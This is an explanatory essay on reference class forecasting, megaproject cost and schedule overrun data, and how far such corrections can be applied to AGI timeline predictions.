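# Reference class forecasting, megaproject overruns and AGI timeline claims

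## How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from the outcomes of similar past projects, which are called the reference class. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky set out the reasoning in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that was republished as a book chapter in 1979. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher then at Aalborg University in Denmark, later turned this reasoning into a working procedure, and in 2004 the British government began requiring local authorities to use it when seeking money for transport schemes.

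The method corrects forecasts for overruns, which are common in large projects. Flyvbjerg found in *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009) that nine in ten of 258 transport projects in 20 countries went over budget. Artificial intelligence companies name years by which they expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If bridges and IT systems usually finish late, should forecasts for AGI be later than the companies' dates, and by how much?

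AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same definition, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which also requires firms and governments to put capable systems to use. That could happen long after the systems are developed. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software can spread much faster than wiring.

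The people who put dates on AGI are roughly developers, investors, independent forecasters and the researchers who answer surveys. Among developers, Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, expected a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, his definition of AGI, within two to three years, according to "'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Among independent forecasters, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher bar than AGI, in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026). Surveyed researchers gave much later dates. In the latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues knew of in early 2026, which dates from 2023, the median answer for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Investors show their expectations mostly through the money they commit, which the RAND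 review counts as an informed bet by people with something to lose.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, which concerns only the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns similar cases. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. A forecaster who works from the details and plan of the case takes the *inside view*, and one who starts from the outcomes of similar past cases takes the *outside view*. Some writers also use "outside view" for expert opinion or trend extrapolation, but here it means only forecasting from similar past cases.

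The inside view tends to produce low estimates, even from planners who are neither dishonest nor hopeful, because people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely mishaps will occur. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and many other things go right. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will. Adding some slack to the estimate rarely helps enough, since the padded figure stays too close to the first one. Kahneman and Tversky called this the *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate the time or cost of their own project despite knowing that similar projects overran.

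In the classic demonstration, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were near the end of their honours theses and asked them to predict as accurately as they could when they would hand in. The students who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Those averages leave out four students who had still not submitted when record-keeping stopped two semesters later, so the average delay for the whole group was longer. Fewer than a third of the group met their predicted date. The interviewer had also asked when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and more than half of the students missed that date too.

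The students' predictions were still informative. They had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so the students who expected to take longer generally did. In other experiments in the same paper, the optimism disappeared when the researchers made students connect their past experience with the new prediction. People who predicted when *somebody else* would finish expected the task to take longer than it did. The planning fallacy is therefore a finding about people forecasting their own work. It may well apply to a company predicting when its own AI system will be ready. A survey respondent who is mostly guessing at other people's progress may not share the bias, and adding years to that respondent's date could make it less accurate.

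In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's encounter with the outside view. A team of academics and teachers in Israel was writing a curriculum for a new high-school subject, and its members each wrote down how long they thought the remaining work would take. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall comparable teams at the same stage. The expert answered that about 40 percent of them had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. There was also no reason to think the present team was better than those. The expert had known this when writing down an estimate of 30 months or less. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. A reference class that included only completed projects would have left out the 40 percent of teams that gave up.

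### The five-step correction

Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to keep the inside view. They thought experts' hunches held useful but distorted information, and they wrote a procedure for an analyst to follow with an expert. Their running example is a publisher predicting a book's sales.

1. Choose the reference class. It could be books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels generally. A broad class has plenty of data but lumps unlike things together. A narrow one compares like with like, and may contain nothing resembling the result to come.
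2. Estimate how outcomes vary within the class, which means at least the average and some idea of the spread. Suppose that books in the category sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and says 12,000.
4. Judge how predictable such cases are. The measure is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, written ρ, which is 0 when predictions are worthless and 1 when they are perfect. Old forecasts would supply it, if anyone kept them. Failing that, the analyst can ask how often the expert would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is a proportion p, then 2p − 1 is a rough stand-in for ρ. A publisher who would be right 80 percent of the time gets 0.6.
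5. Pull the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

For the book, that gives 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A publisher with perfect foresight has ρ = 1 and should keep the 12,000. If the publisher's impressions have no relation to sales, ρ is 0 and the forecast should be 4,000 for every manuscript. ρ also determines how uncertain the forecast should be. Under standard assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. That is 80 percent of the width when ρ is 0.6 and 92 percent when ρ is 0.4, so knowing something about the case reduces the uncertainty surprisingly little.

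Step 4 is hard to apply to AGI because there is no record of resolved forecasts from which to calculate ρ, so a forecaster has to guess it. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The formula corrects predictions that stray too far from the average in either direction, but it does much less about a bias that a whole group shares. The thesis students took 55.5 days on average but predicted 33.9, and the correlation between their predicted and actual times was 0.77. The formula raises the average prediction to about 38.9 days, which is still more than two weeks short. It leaves most of their optimism in place because the students were good at predicting who would take longer than others, which made the correlation high.

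Kahneman and Tversky already had a remedy, which was to change the units of the forecast. Experts asked what a new product will cost to develop start adding up components, but if they are asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget, they start thinking about other products that went over budget. On average the students took 1.64 times as long as they had predicted, so multiplying a prediction by 1.64 directly removes the bias they shared. Percentages also make development projects in quite different technologies comparable, because the overruns all reflect how realistic the planning was, even when the costs have little in common.

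I think it is fair to call this change of units the entire licence for setting an AI laboratory beside a railway.

The comparison between megaprojects and AGI rests on the idea that promised dates slip in similar ways whatever is promised, not on any similarity in the engineering. But Kahneman and Tversky themselves described some forecasting problems as essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases to draw on. One of their examples was the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. A date for AGI looks much more like that than like the opening date of a bypass.

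Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically. Flyvbjerg later cited their work among experimental demonstrations that the method beats conventional forecasting, which is more than the 1977 text supports.

### From past overruns to a British uplift

Flyvbjerg's version has three steps. The forecaster identifies a class of past projects that is broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project, establishes how outcomes were distributed in that class, and places the new project at a suitable point in the distribution. This version replaces the explicit estimate of predictability with a strong default that the new project is average, because placing the project takes some intuition, which can reintroduce optimism, as Flyvbjerg (2004) warned in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport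 Planning*. Planners who want a smaller correction need hard evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors did.

The British Treasury made the procedure official. In 2003 it told departments that project appraisers were systematically too optimistic and should adjust their estimates using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to supply the numbers for transport. The department published the result in August 2004, and from then on local authorities seeking transport funding had to apply the adjustments.

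For roads, Flyvbjerg had data on 172 finished projects, 128 of them British. Each project's overrun is the difference between its final cost and the budget at the decision to build, as a percentage of that budget, with inflation removed. When the overruns are ranked from smallest to largest, the figure is 10 percent two fifths of the way up the ranking, 15 percent halfway up and 32 percent four fifths of the way up. If every project had started with an extra 32 percent in its budget, four in five would have stayed within it. A planner who accepts a 20 percent risk of overrun therefore adds 32 percent to the estimate. This addition is the *uplift*, and plotting it against the accepted risk gives the uplift curve.

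| Type of project | 50% risk of overrun | 40% risk | 30% risk | 20% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads (172 past projects) | 15% | 24% | 27% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail (46) | 40% | 45% | 51% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels (34) | 23% | 26% | 34% | 55% | 83% |

A motorway estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, and £145 million to reduce the risk to 10 percent. A £300 million metro needs £420 million and £504 million for the same two levels of risk. Flyvbjerg's worked example mistakenly gives £504 million for a 20 percent risk, where the 57 percent uplift comes to £471 million, and the error remains in the 2006 article. Bridges and tunnels need a smaller uplift than rail at even odds but a larger one at 10 percent risk, because a few of them had very large overruns. Only three or four projects exceeded the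 83 percent uplift for that level of risk, so the far end of the curve is much less reliable than the middle.

Which column to use depends on how well the funder can absorb an overrun. A ministry that funds many schemes can budget for a 50 percent chance of staying within the estimate on each, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. The sponsor of a single scheme with no reserve should budget for 80 or 90 percent certainty. Forecasts of AGI's arrival also depend on the level of certainty, since the year by which it is 50 percent likely to have arrived differs from the year by which it is 90 percent likely. A correction that gives only a new year is therefore incomplete unless it also states the probability.

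The first recorded use of the method was in October 2004, for a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, which brought the total to about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the case for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million for a 50 percent chance of overrun and £400 million for a 20 percent chance. Arup thought even these figures were low, because the uplifts are meant for estimates made at the decision to build, and the tram was still at an earlier stage, when estimates are less certain.

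All of these percentages are for cost. Flyvbjerg had too little data in 2004 to produce uplifts for construction time, so anyone who adds 40 percent to an AGI timeline based on the rail figure is applying a cost correction to a schedule. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a study for the same department, later provided schedule figures. These were lower than the cost figures at the middle of the range, with half of 133 rail projects overrunning their schedule by 20 percent or less, measured from the approval of the full business case.

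The same study reviewed whether the method works. Its best evidence came from 420 building projects in Turkey, where reference class forecasts of cost were more accurate than conventional ones, especially early on. The support from British offshore wind came from samples of nine and ten projects. Oxford Global Projects holds Flyvbjerg's database and so has an interest in the method, but its conclusion was guarded. It found that the method outperforms others only when the projects are large enough, the class has enough of them, and the new project really resembles the old ones. A forecaster could easily find twenty or thirty large projects with a promised completion date, but would have to argue that they resemble an attempt to build AGI.

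## What the megaproject data show

The British uplifts of 2004 were based on 252 transport projects. Flyvbjerg's database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 of them across 23 types, from solar farms to nuclear waste storage. These projects are in 126 countries and are worth $4.97 trillion in 2025 prices. Almost half are IT projects.

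Some project owners opened their accounts to the researchers. The other records came from public documents such as audit reports and academic studies. The researchers left out interviews, questionnaires and newspaper articles, which they consider unreliable. After removing inflation, they divided each project's actual cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. A ratio of 1 means the project came in on budget, and 1.73 means it cost 73 percent more than the estimate.

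| Type of project | Number | Average cost ratio | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Mining | 886 | 1.27 | 17% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 1.52 | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
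| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
| Nuclear storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

IT projects and hydroelectric dams have almost the same average cost overrun, but dams are twice as likely to end up more than 50 percent over budget. A smaller number of projects with much larger overruns must be raising the IT average.

About half of the 11,011 projects (5,596) went over budget. The average ratio for the whole set is still about 1.5, because the overruns were much larger than the savings. The typical project in this dataset therefore cost roughly what its owner expected, and the average greatly overstates the usual overrun.

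### Fat tails

A single project can change an average considerably. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) gives an average cost overrun of 96 percent for 269 hydroelectric dams. One of those dams, Visegrad, went 5,142 percent over its estimate. Without Visegrad the average drops to about 77 percent, while the median of 32 percent hardly changes.

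A distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average like this. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou measure the fatness with a number called alpha (α). They fitted a Pareto distribution, a formula often used for very large incomes, to the projects that went over budget:

share of tail projects with a cost ratio above x = (x₀ ÷ x)^α

Here x₀ is the ratio at which the tail begins, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. For projects built from repeated standard units, such as solar panels, α is 2.63, and each doubling of the ratio leaves about a sixth as many projects above it. For all other projects, α is 0.97, and each doubling leaves about half as many. If the tail begins at twice the budget, about one tail project in 430 would reach twenty times its budget with an α of 2.63, compared with about one in nine with an α of 0.97.

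An average is useless when α is 1 or less. If α is 1, then of 1,000 projects that cost at least twice their estimates, about 500 will cost between two and four times the estimate, 250 between four and eight times, 125 between eight and sixteen times, and so on. Each band has half as many projects as the one before, but their ratios of cost to estimate are twice as large, so every band adds about the same amount to the total. A larger sample reaches higher bands, so the average keeps rising as projects are added. It rises even faster when α is below 1. The average therefore depends mostly on how many projects are in the sample and whether they include an extreme overrun.

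When α is between 1 and 2, an average exists, but estimating it accurately takes an enormous sample. Above 2, ordinary statistics start to work. Any infinite average is a property of the fitted curve, since real spending stops when owners run out of money or patience. Medians and other percentiles remain usable however fat the tail is. The British uplifts are percentiles, so reference class forecasting can still work with a fat tail as long as the forecast isn't based on a mean.

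The 2.63 is the figure for what the researchers call *modular natives*, which are built from units designed for repetition from the start. The group consists of solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines. Its 612 projects went 12 percent over budget on average, compared with 54 percent for the other 19 types. Eight percent of the modular natives went more than 50 percent over budget, compared with 19 percent of the other projects.

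This comparison is weaker than its significance tests suggest. The researchers ranked the 23 project types by average overrun and then classed the four with the lowest as modular natives, so the group was certain to show low overruns. Pipelines make up 437 of the group's 612 projects, and their average ratio of 1.14 is almost identical to that of roads, which the researchers put in the other group. They admit that nobody has a sound way of measuring modularity, and they want others to repeat the test on new data. Repetition may well still make building more predictable, and AI developers' dates would deserve more trust if training successive models were as repetitive as laying pipe.

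The 0.97 figure also describes construction poorly, because more than half of the projects behind it are IT projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) found that IT is the only one of the 23 project types with an α of 1 or less. Railways, dams and nuclear power stations have tails thin enough for an average to exist, at least in theory.

### The power law in IT costs

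The most detailed evidence on IT comes from *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), which covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half the records came from companies and half from the US government through freedom of information requests. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 projects. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it, but the mean ratio was 1.8. In the worst case, a small job to customise a workflow had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. That job alone adds about six percentage points to the average overrun of all 4,677 projects.

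Among the 495 projects that cost more than twice their budget, the ratio of final cost to budget followed a power law, or Pareto, distribution. A lognormal curve, the main alternative, fitted significantly worse. The fitted power law implies that about one IT project in 30 costs at least five times its budget, an outcome that a manager who assumes a bell curve would treat as practically impossible.

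The 2022 paper reports an exponent of 2.3, but its formula defines the exponent differently, so 1 must be subtracted to compare it with the 2026 alphas. The resulting value of 1.3 implies that an average exists, whereas the 2026 paper's value of 1 or less implies that it does not. The estimate depends heavily on where the tail is taken to begin. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues started it at between about 7 and 19 times the budget, their estimate also fell too low for an average to exist. It is therefore unsettled whether IT overruns have a true average, though the $1,500 job leaves little doubt that the tail is fat.

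Published average overruns have not converged. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, reported an average overrun of 27 percent for 1,471 IT projects. The figure was 80 percent in the 2022 study and 73 percent in 2026. A change in the mix of projects may explain some of the jump, but a very fat tail also produces unstable averages.

The 2022 paper proposes that extreme IT overruns occur because trouble in one part of a system spreads to the parts that depend on it. The researchers simulated systems of 300 components. About half the components had no links, most of the others had a few, and one had 75. In each simulated project, one component picked at random ran over its budget, and everything that depended on it, directly or through other components, ran over by the same amount. Across 5,000 projects, the total overruns followed a power law.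 But the researchers chose the pattern of links and allowed the first overrun to be as large as 280 times the component's cost, so the simulation shows only that a chain reaction could produce a power-law tail.

### Delays are a different matter

All the figures so far are about money rather than dates, which are what AGI claims concern. Schedule records are scarcer than cost records, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier's report to the Canadian inquiry gives both average cost overruns and average delays, measured from the decision to build.

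| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 0% |
| Wind power | 13% | 22% |
| Roads | 24% | 20% |
| Coal, gas and oil power | 31% | 36% |
| Tunnels | 38% | 22% |
| Rail | 41% | 48% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 96% | 42% |
| Nuclear power | 122% | 65% |

Where cost overruns are moderate, delays are about as large in percentage terms, and sometimes larger. Dams and nuclear power stations have very large cost overruns, but their delays are about half as large. A sponsor can often spend extra money to stay on schedule, which would turn some of the delay into cost.

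Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should we build more large dams?*, studied 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007, including some for irrigation and flood control. The dams opened 2.3 years late on average. The mean schedule overrun was 44 percent and the median was 27 percent. Extreme delays were less common than extreme cost overruns. Neither cost nor schedule forecasts improved over the seven decades.

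The clearest comparison of cost and schedule overruns is for nuclear projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study by Oxford Global Projects for the Swiss Energy Foundation, pools data on about 200 nuclear power stations and waste stores. The foundation had already called for a bigger safety margin in Swiss nuclear budgets. For an even chance of staying within the estimate, a planner would have to add 67 percent to the cost but 40 percent to the schedule. The uplifts rise to 202 and 104 percent for an 80 percent chance, and to 427 and 163 percent for a 95 percent chance. A nuclear project planned to take five years would need seven years for an even chance and a little over ten for an 80 percent chance. Applying the 80 percent cost uplift to the schedule by mistake would give about fifteen years. Extreme delays do still happen, with the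 longest in the data at 2,200 percent.

Cost overruns are also a weak predictor of schedule overruns. In the nuclear data, the correlation between the two is 0.39, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that only 2 percent of dams had extreme overruns in both cost and schedule.

In IT, too, extreme schedule overruns are rarer than extreme cost overruns. For the 962 projects in the 2022 study with schedule records, the schedule exponent was 3.3. That is 2.3 on the scale of the 2026 alphas, where the cost exponent was 1.3. Doubling the schedule ratio leaves about a fifth as many projects above it, while doubling the cost ratio leaves about two fifths. In the 2011 sample, the worst sixth of projects cost 200 percent more than planned but took less than 70 percent longer. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found in *Overspend?* that public-sector IT projects took 24 percent longer than planned on average,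 although the typical one had no cost overrun.

An older study by Little, cited in the 2022 paper, found worse overruns at one company, where 106 software development projects took on average twice as long as estimated. The worst overran its estimate by almost 700 percent. Three other studies in the same literature survey, each covering between 32 and 89 projects, reported average delays of 22 or 23 percent, so one company's habits can apparently matter more than the type of work.

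Cost overruns are usually a greater risk than delays, but Hong Kong's major roadworks are an exception. In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) calculated uplifts from 25 finished projects. To have a 50 percent chance of staying within the adjusted budget and schedule, planners had to add 13 percent to the first official cost estimate and 26 percent to the first official schedule. For an 80 percent chance, they had to add 44 and 75 percent.

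The schedule data support a much smaller correction than the famous cost disasters do. Large dams and nuclear projects typically run late by about a quarter to two fifths of the planned time, and doubling the planned time would have been enough for nearly four in five nuclear projects. The data don't support tripling an AI company's timeline by analogy with megaprojects.

### How far to trust the figures

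All of these percentages depend on which estimate is used as the baseline. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou point out that overruns would look much larger if researchers measured them from early feasibility studies. Hong Kong's government records an estimate for its projects at three stages. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an average delay of 58 percent from the first estimate, 30 percent from the second and 18 percent from the last, when the project was ready for tender. The average cost overrun was 11 percent from the first estimate and slightly below zero from the last. An executive's remark about AGI in an interview is closer to the first of these estimates, or to something even earlier.

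The researchers also depend on owners willing to share their records. For the 2022 IT study, they approached 367 companies, and 29 agreed. They argue that companies with good records and nothing to hide probably manage projects better than most, so that true overruns are worse than the published ones. In the paper, public projects had a mean cost ratio of 2.1, against 1.4 for private projects. This fits their argument, because most of the public projects were US federal ones, whose records agencies had to release by law, but governments may simply be worse at IT. Public sources could also bias the larger dataset in the opposite direction, because auditors tend to examine projects that are already in trouble. The researchers checked that the fat tails appeared in each type of source.

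Abandoned projects are a more serious gap. The 2022 study excluded them because organisations rarely keep final figures for them. Leaving them out probably makes the cost record look better than it was. Abandoned projects also have no completion date, so a schedule uplift calculated from finished projects applies to a new project only on the assumption that it will finish. It cannot account for outcomes like that of the curriculum teams that gave up.

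Researchers disagree most sharply about how large overruns are and why they happen. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the standard account in a 2018 article on transport projects with "fake news" in its title. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 papers by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes the objections of Love and various co-authors, who blame project complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight more than systematic bias. They say that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that experiments on individuals may be a poor guide because teams produce the estimates for large projects. They also object that forecasters can use past data to measure known risks but not entirely new kinds of surprises.

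Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had broken every rule for studying overruns. They argued that overruns have fat tails, which random error would not explain, and that bias is the root cause. They treat bad ground and scope changes as things planners were too optimistic about. Cantarelli, who co-wrote that reply, and Pinto, who has published with Love, both worked on the 2025 review. Because the team has links to both sides, its description of the science as "far from settled" carries some weight.

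Part of the dispute about the size of overruns is again about the baseline. Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build because he wants to know whether the people who made it were well informed. Some places also do better than others. Chapman studied road and rail projects in Sweden and found that the roads typically went 2.7 percent over budget, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that planners everywhere lowball their estimates. A typical figure can hide very large overruns, but that is also true of Flyvbjerg's IT data, where the median project was on budget and underruns were as common as overruns. His IT data give Love's side a fair amount of support about ordinary projects but very little about the disasters.

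A forecaster can use the record without settling the argument about causes. A correction based on it works only if the next planner errs as earlier ones did, and Sweden shows that planners' errors can differ even between countries that build the same kind of road.

### Whether the corrected forecasts were more accurate

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested their cost uplifts on 18 road projects in Hong Kong. For each project, they calculated the uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether these would have covered its cost. The uplift meant to give a 50 percent chance of covering the cost was sufficient in 9 of the 18 cases, and the uplift meant to give an 80 percent chance was sufficient in 14. The researchers concluded that their reference class was robust.

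The first result was guaranteed. If you remove one of 18 different numbers, the median of the other 17 will be above it if it came from the lower half and below it if it came from the upper half. The score is therefore 9 out of 18 whatever the numbers are, and the 80 percent test works in much the same way. The list of outcomes does show that the class is little help in predicting the result for a single road, since the projects ranged from 52 percent under the estimate to 68 percent over.

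Britain offers a more meaningful test because planners there used the method on projects that had not yet been built. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 39 large transport projects approved by the government after 2003 and finished before 2019. They went over budget by an average of 5 percent, compared with an average of 38 percent for earlier projects in a 2002 review for the Treasury. Park concluded that reference class forecasting had worked as promised.

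The two groups are not very similar. The earlier review covered 50 large public projects of various kinds, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which overrun less than most other kinds of project. The later budgets also included the uplifts. Adding money to every budget shrinks overruns even if forecasters know no more about any particular project than before. This still helps a ministry have the money it needs. But better knowledge of individual projects should also narrow the spread of outcomes, and the spread stayed wide, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points and a range from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over.

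Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead. The American budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70 percent of the time and were sufficient in 53 percent of cases, while the British budgets were supposed to be sufficient half the time and were sufficient in 62 percent. The British uplifts may even have been too generous, as an official at the Department for Transport had suggested to Flyvbjerg's team in 2012. With only 39 British projects, though, a result of 62 percent instead of 50 could easily be luck. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the American level of certainty, their average overrun was significantly lower than the American one, but the difference for roads alone was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The American outcomes varied less, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

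Most other tests apply the method to completed projects to see how well it would have done. In the largest, the Turkish study of 420 buildings, the method lost its early advantage once the design was complete, and ordinary statistical models that used the detailed estimates did better. This roughly fits Kahneman and Tversky's formula, which gives the details of a case more weight when they predict the outcome well.

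Smaller comparisons gave mixed results. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasting beat both a risk simulation and a standard technique for tracking progress, but they tested it on a single construction project, and it did better only when the reference class closely resembled that project. In a study of Australian road projects, *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) found that combining reference class forecasting with the usual fixed contingency was more accurate than the fixed contingency alone. A detailed estimate of each project's risks was more accurate still, though on a small sample. For nine American nuclear plants being dismantled, traditional estimates sometimes did better at moderate levels of certainty, and reference class forecasts did better at high ones. A study of 110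 Icelandic transport projects found no pressing reason to switch to the method, since existing forecasts were already good. Themsen followed one Danish megaproject for years and concluded that the method had not improved its cost estimate.

Greater caution can also lead a lender to reject worthwhile projects, and tests of accuracy don't measure that loss. Jenkins and colleagues worked out what would have happened if the World Bank had used reference class forecasts to screen 57 hydropower projects it had financed. The forecasts would have ruled out some dams that lost money, but also some that turned out to be worth building, and the portfolio's overall economic performance would not have improved.

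Nearly all of this evidence is about cost. Park notes that the Treasury requires the method for durations too, but that the Department for Transport applies it only to costs, so even the British experience doesn't test whether the method improves forecasts of completion dates. Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma searched the literature in 2017 and found no experimental, statistically validated research on whether the method works outside engineering projects.

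## Stating an AGI claim so that it can be checked

Researchers can measure how late a railway opened because its owner approved a dated plan and anyone can see whether the trains are running. AGI predictions seldom come with anything so definite. Before correcting one, a forecaster has to write down the predicted event, its date or probability, who made the prediction and when, and the test that would settle whether the event had happened.

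A claim's date and speaker both matter, because "two years away" means a different date each time somebody repeats it and because the planning fallacy concerns people's own projects. Some forecasts also carry a condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If governments halted the work before then, it would be unfair to count the forecast as wrong.

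The test is the part of an AGI claim that speakers most often leave out. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a threshold. Naming a benchmark would have only partly solved the problem. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A prediction that it would score at least 90 percent could therefore have been right or wrong depending on the software.

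### What the date refers to

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a single date for AGI can refer to. *Capability* is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* is when widely used products or workflows include it. *Change in society* is when the effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

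Economists expect a long gap between the stages. In a March 2026 study by Karger and colleagues, economists' median forecast was that even if AI progressed rapidly, 55 percent of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62.6 percent in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. A railway's opening date corresponds most closely to deployment, so a schedule uplift from railways doesn't transfer neatly to a claim about the first working system in a laboratory.

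The wording of the event can change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, which full automation also requires. That explanation doesn't fit the survey very well, because the researchers were asked when all occupations would become fully *automatable*, which still depends on what machines can do. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is therefore strong evidence that wording affects forecasts, but poor evidence about how long deployment takes.

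The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI much more precisely. The system must be on sale and outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived if more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. In answers from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions, also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

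The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The overall chance reaches 50 percent in the year by which AGI has arrived in 62.5 percent of the remaining cases (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put 75 percent of those cases before 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. The survey is careful, but a footnote to its results describes AGI as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of tasks, which is a higher bar than beating nine in ten professionals.

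Better definitions would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Most likely date, median and target

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a forecast at the end of 2009 in which these distinctions are unusually clear. For a decade, Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, adding that sceptics would deny it when it came. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), Legg spread the prediction over a range of years. The most likely year, or mode, was still about 2025, but the average was 2028 because the forecast included a chance of arrival in the 2030s. Legg was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

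The *median* is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as most AGI forecasts do, the median falls after the most likely year. A median already includes some allowance for delay, which a most likely date may not, so adding a full construction uplift to a median could count the same delays twice.

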